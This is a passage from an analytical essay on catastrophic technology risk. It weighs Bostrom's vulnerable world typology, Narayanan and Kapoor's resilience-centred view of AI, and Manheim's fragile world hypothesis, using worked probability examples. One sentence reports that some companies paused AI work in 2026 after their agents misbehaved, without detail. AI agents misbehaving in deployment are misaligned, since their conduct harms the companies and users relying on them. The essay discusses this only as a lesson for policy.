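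The structural remedy has a good record within countries. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recall that American steamboat, meatpacking and garment companies once competed at the expense of safety. They argue that such races end when regulation makes companies pay for the harm they cause. Their modern example is self-driving cars, where Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, leads the industry, whereas Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise fell behind after losing its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor think that poor safety helped cause these failures. The comparison covers only a few companies, and Uber was punished after somebody had died, but the cases suggest that incentives can favour caution. Their counterexample is social media, where it is much harder to prove that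 a product caused a particular harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor are less convincing about competition between countries. They see no straightforward reason for states to race at the expense of safety, because accidents would mainly hurt the country that allowed them. Nuclear power, unlike nuclear weapons, never led to an arms race. But if an AI accident could spread across borders, the reckless country would create a risk externality in Bostrom's sense. They also leave out military AI, and therefore much of Type-2a.

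The triad does not help decide which harms to deal with first. An official who could fund only one programme would find deepfake fraud and engineered plague under the same heading, with the same three suggestions about motives, incentives and access. To choose between them, she would need to know how much harm one success could do, how many people could bring it about and whether punishment would deter them. Those facts also determine which remedy could work. Background checks, for example, are practical if only 500 laboratory workers could cause the harm, but not if anyone could do it at home.

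### Harms below the threshold

Some harms below Bostrom's threshold are enormous. If an invention killed a million people every year for a century, the total would be 100 million deaths, less than a tenth of the number he requires. Preventing those deaths would deserve great effort, but the invention would not count as any of his types of vulnerability.

Narayanan and Kapoor list many serious but not catastrophic dangers of AI, including entrenched discrimination, job losses in particular occupations, inequality and the decline of the free press. They think these dangers will matter far more than the catastrophic ones if AI develops as earlier technologies did. Their list also includes mass surveillance, which is one of Bostrom's remedies. A reader who counted only events above his threshold would therefore miss much of the harm this remedy could cause.

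### The fragile world hypothesis

Bostrom's typology also overlooks failures that spread through connected systems. In his metaphor the danger comes from a black ball, but David Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* argues that white and grey balls, inventions that are useful or at worst mixed, could be enough. Together they could make civilization so dependent on complicated systems that one failure could bring it down. Manheim proposes this as a fifth kind of vulnerability. The idea is nearly as old as the typology, since a draft called *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World* (Manheim, 2018) is dated 16 December 2018.

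Manheim's main example is farming. A farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and draft animals, and the family could often borrow from a neighbour if something went wrong. A modern farm may need satellites, computer chips, an internet connection and software on distant servers. If the servers fail, a dairy farmer may not know what feed is in stock, because the paper records no longer exist.

In his simplest model, a system stops if any of its N components fails. If component i fails with probability Fᵢ, and failures are independent, the system fails with probability

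1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − F_N).

If a system fails when any one of its 50 components fails, and each component has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, the system has about a 40 per cent chance of failing. Giving every component an equally reliable, independent backup would reduce that to 0.5 per cent. But if all the components and backups also rely on one supplier with its own 1 per cent chance of failing, the risk rises to about 1.5 per cent, and most of it comes from a supplier that the designers may not have known the components shared.

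Carmakers discovered such a supplier in 2011, when the tsunami in Japan shut down a factory that sold pigment to all their suppliers of metallic paint. Manheim expects companies to invest too little in preventing such failures, because each one ignores the losses its own failure would cause others. Moderate investment could even make the worst case more severe. If it prevents most small failures, engineers may keep adding complexity until a rare failure affects far more than they can repair.

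His full hypothesis is that if technological development continues indefinitely, fragility will grow until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain. He assumes that at least one vital system, such as agriculture or transport, keeps becoming more efficient and less robust, that people never become rich enough to afford plenty of spare capacity, and that some weaknesses stay hard to find. Collapse also requires that people cannot return to simpler systems, and that failures spread or happen together.

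These assumptions are plausible, but the evidence for total collapse is thin. The paint shortage showed that companies can share a hidden weakness, yet the car industry survived it. Manheim himself says the risk to farming is probably not yet critical. Calling collapse "almost certain" also means little without a date, since a constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year adds up to 99 per cent after about 4,600 years. A weaker version described on the EA Forum is easier to defend. It holds that collapse is not inevitable but deserves as much concern as extinction because rebuilding would be so difficult. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) also covers the subject, using complex adaptive systems and tipping points.

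Whether fragility needs a type of its own is debatable. When many companies each cut spare capacity to save a little money, together they put everyone at risk, which looks like Type-2b. Manheim makes this comparison himself when he likens fragility to pollution. A weakness that nobody knows about looks more like Type-0. Neither type describes well how the damage spreads, since a small initial failure can become a disaster only because of how other people have connected their systems. The triad can include this under structure, although Zwetsloot and Dafoe concentrate on incentives and say little about chains of failure.

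The case for a fifth type is stronger on remedies. Manheim agrees that restricting technology and improving global governance could help. He expects little from changing inventors' motives or from policing, because the danger needs no malicious person. Even monitoring every engineer in the world through the Panopticon could detect nothing suspicious. He wants more research into technologies that make systems resilient, and more thought about how each new technology could fail.

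### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor also put resilience at the centre of policy, though mainly for AI. Following the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, they define resilience as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". They contrast it with nonproliferation, which uses licences, export controls or a ban on open-weight models to try to limit how many people can obtain powerful AI.

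Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that limits on who can build AI models can last. Knowledge of how to build them is already widespread, costs keep falling and criminals ignore licensing rules. Limits also leave fewer models in use, so a flaw in one can affect many products. Developers cannot rely on training a model to refuse harmful requests, because the harm often depends on facts the model does not have. A persuasive email to an employee, for example, might be marketing or part of a fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences outside the model, in spam filters, safer browsers and staff training. For biological weapons, they would control dangerous materials and equipment.

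*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, adds that nuclear nonproliferation was expensive but partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, whereas AI has no equivalent bottleneck. Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary if it acts before harm has occurred, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal government. The Panopticon would easily meet the first two criteria, since it would monitor eight billion people to stop a few thousand before they acted.

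Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from computer security. Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and teenagers brought down leading shopping sites. Defenders responded with better software, faster repairs and rewards for reporting flaws, and they could freely use the same automated tools as attackers to find weaknesses. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful. It succeeded because society survived each attack and could learn from it. The companies that paused AI work in 2026 after their agents misbehaved could also learn from those failures.

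The argument is much weaker if one success is enough to devastate civilization. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts and three independent layers of defence each stop nine in ten. On average one attempt in 1,000 gets through, so the chance of at least one success is 9.5 per cent. If a success kills 1,000 people, the expected toll is 100, and defenders can study what went wrong. If it kills 1.2 billion, a 9.5 per cent risk is far too high, and defenders would learn from the failure only after the catastrophe. Restricting access so that attackers could make only ten attempts would cut the risk to about 1 per cent.

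Resilience can also reduce the harm from a successful attack. Clean indoor air and vaccine stockpiles might turn a plague that would have killed a billion people into one that killed thousands. Nielsen likewise notes that whether a pathogen can cause a pandemic depends partly on the immune systems of the people exposed to it. The resilience argument therefore assumes either that no single successful attack would be devastating, or that defenders can reduce the harm enough in time. This assumption is reasonable for fraud and most cyberattacks, uncertain for engineered pathogens, and false in Bostrom's "moderately easy bio-doom" scenario.

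The two sides agree more about biology than their general positions suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor want better screening of synthetic DNA orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials, and Bostrom would start with much the same list. These measures also restrict access, but to laboratory supplies rather than AI models. Bostrom calls such restrictions "a great way" to reduce some threats, but they fail once the ingredients are everywhere, like the glass and batteries in "easy nukes". Narayanan and Kapoor argue that bioterror is no more an AI risk than an internet risk. This holds only while the later steps remain difficult, and AI could help with those too.

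One can support stronger defences without believing that AI is a normal technology. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical post on LessWrong, rejects that premise but argues that the policy conclusions may still be correct, because slowing defensive work would be especially dangerous if attackers were advancing quickly.

The remaining disagreement is largely about the value of time. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that widely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so restricting access cannot gain much more time than that. They accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. A few months make only a modest difference for recoverable harms. But if an undefended technology carried a 2 per cent chance of devastation each month, six extra months of preparation could avoid about an 11 per cent chance of devastation. Bostrom likewise writes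 that even one month could matter while defences are not yet ready.

A six-month delay only postpones the danger unless somebody uses it to build defences. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government has been poor at building them, because resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, while the president can restrict a few companies much more quickly.
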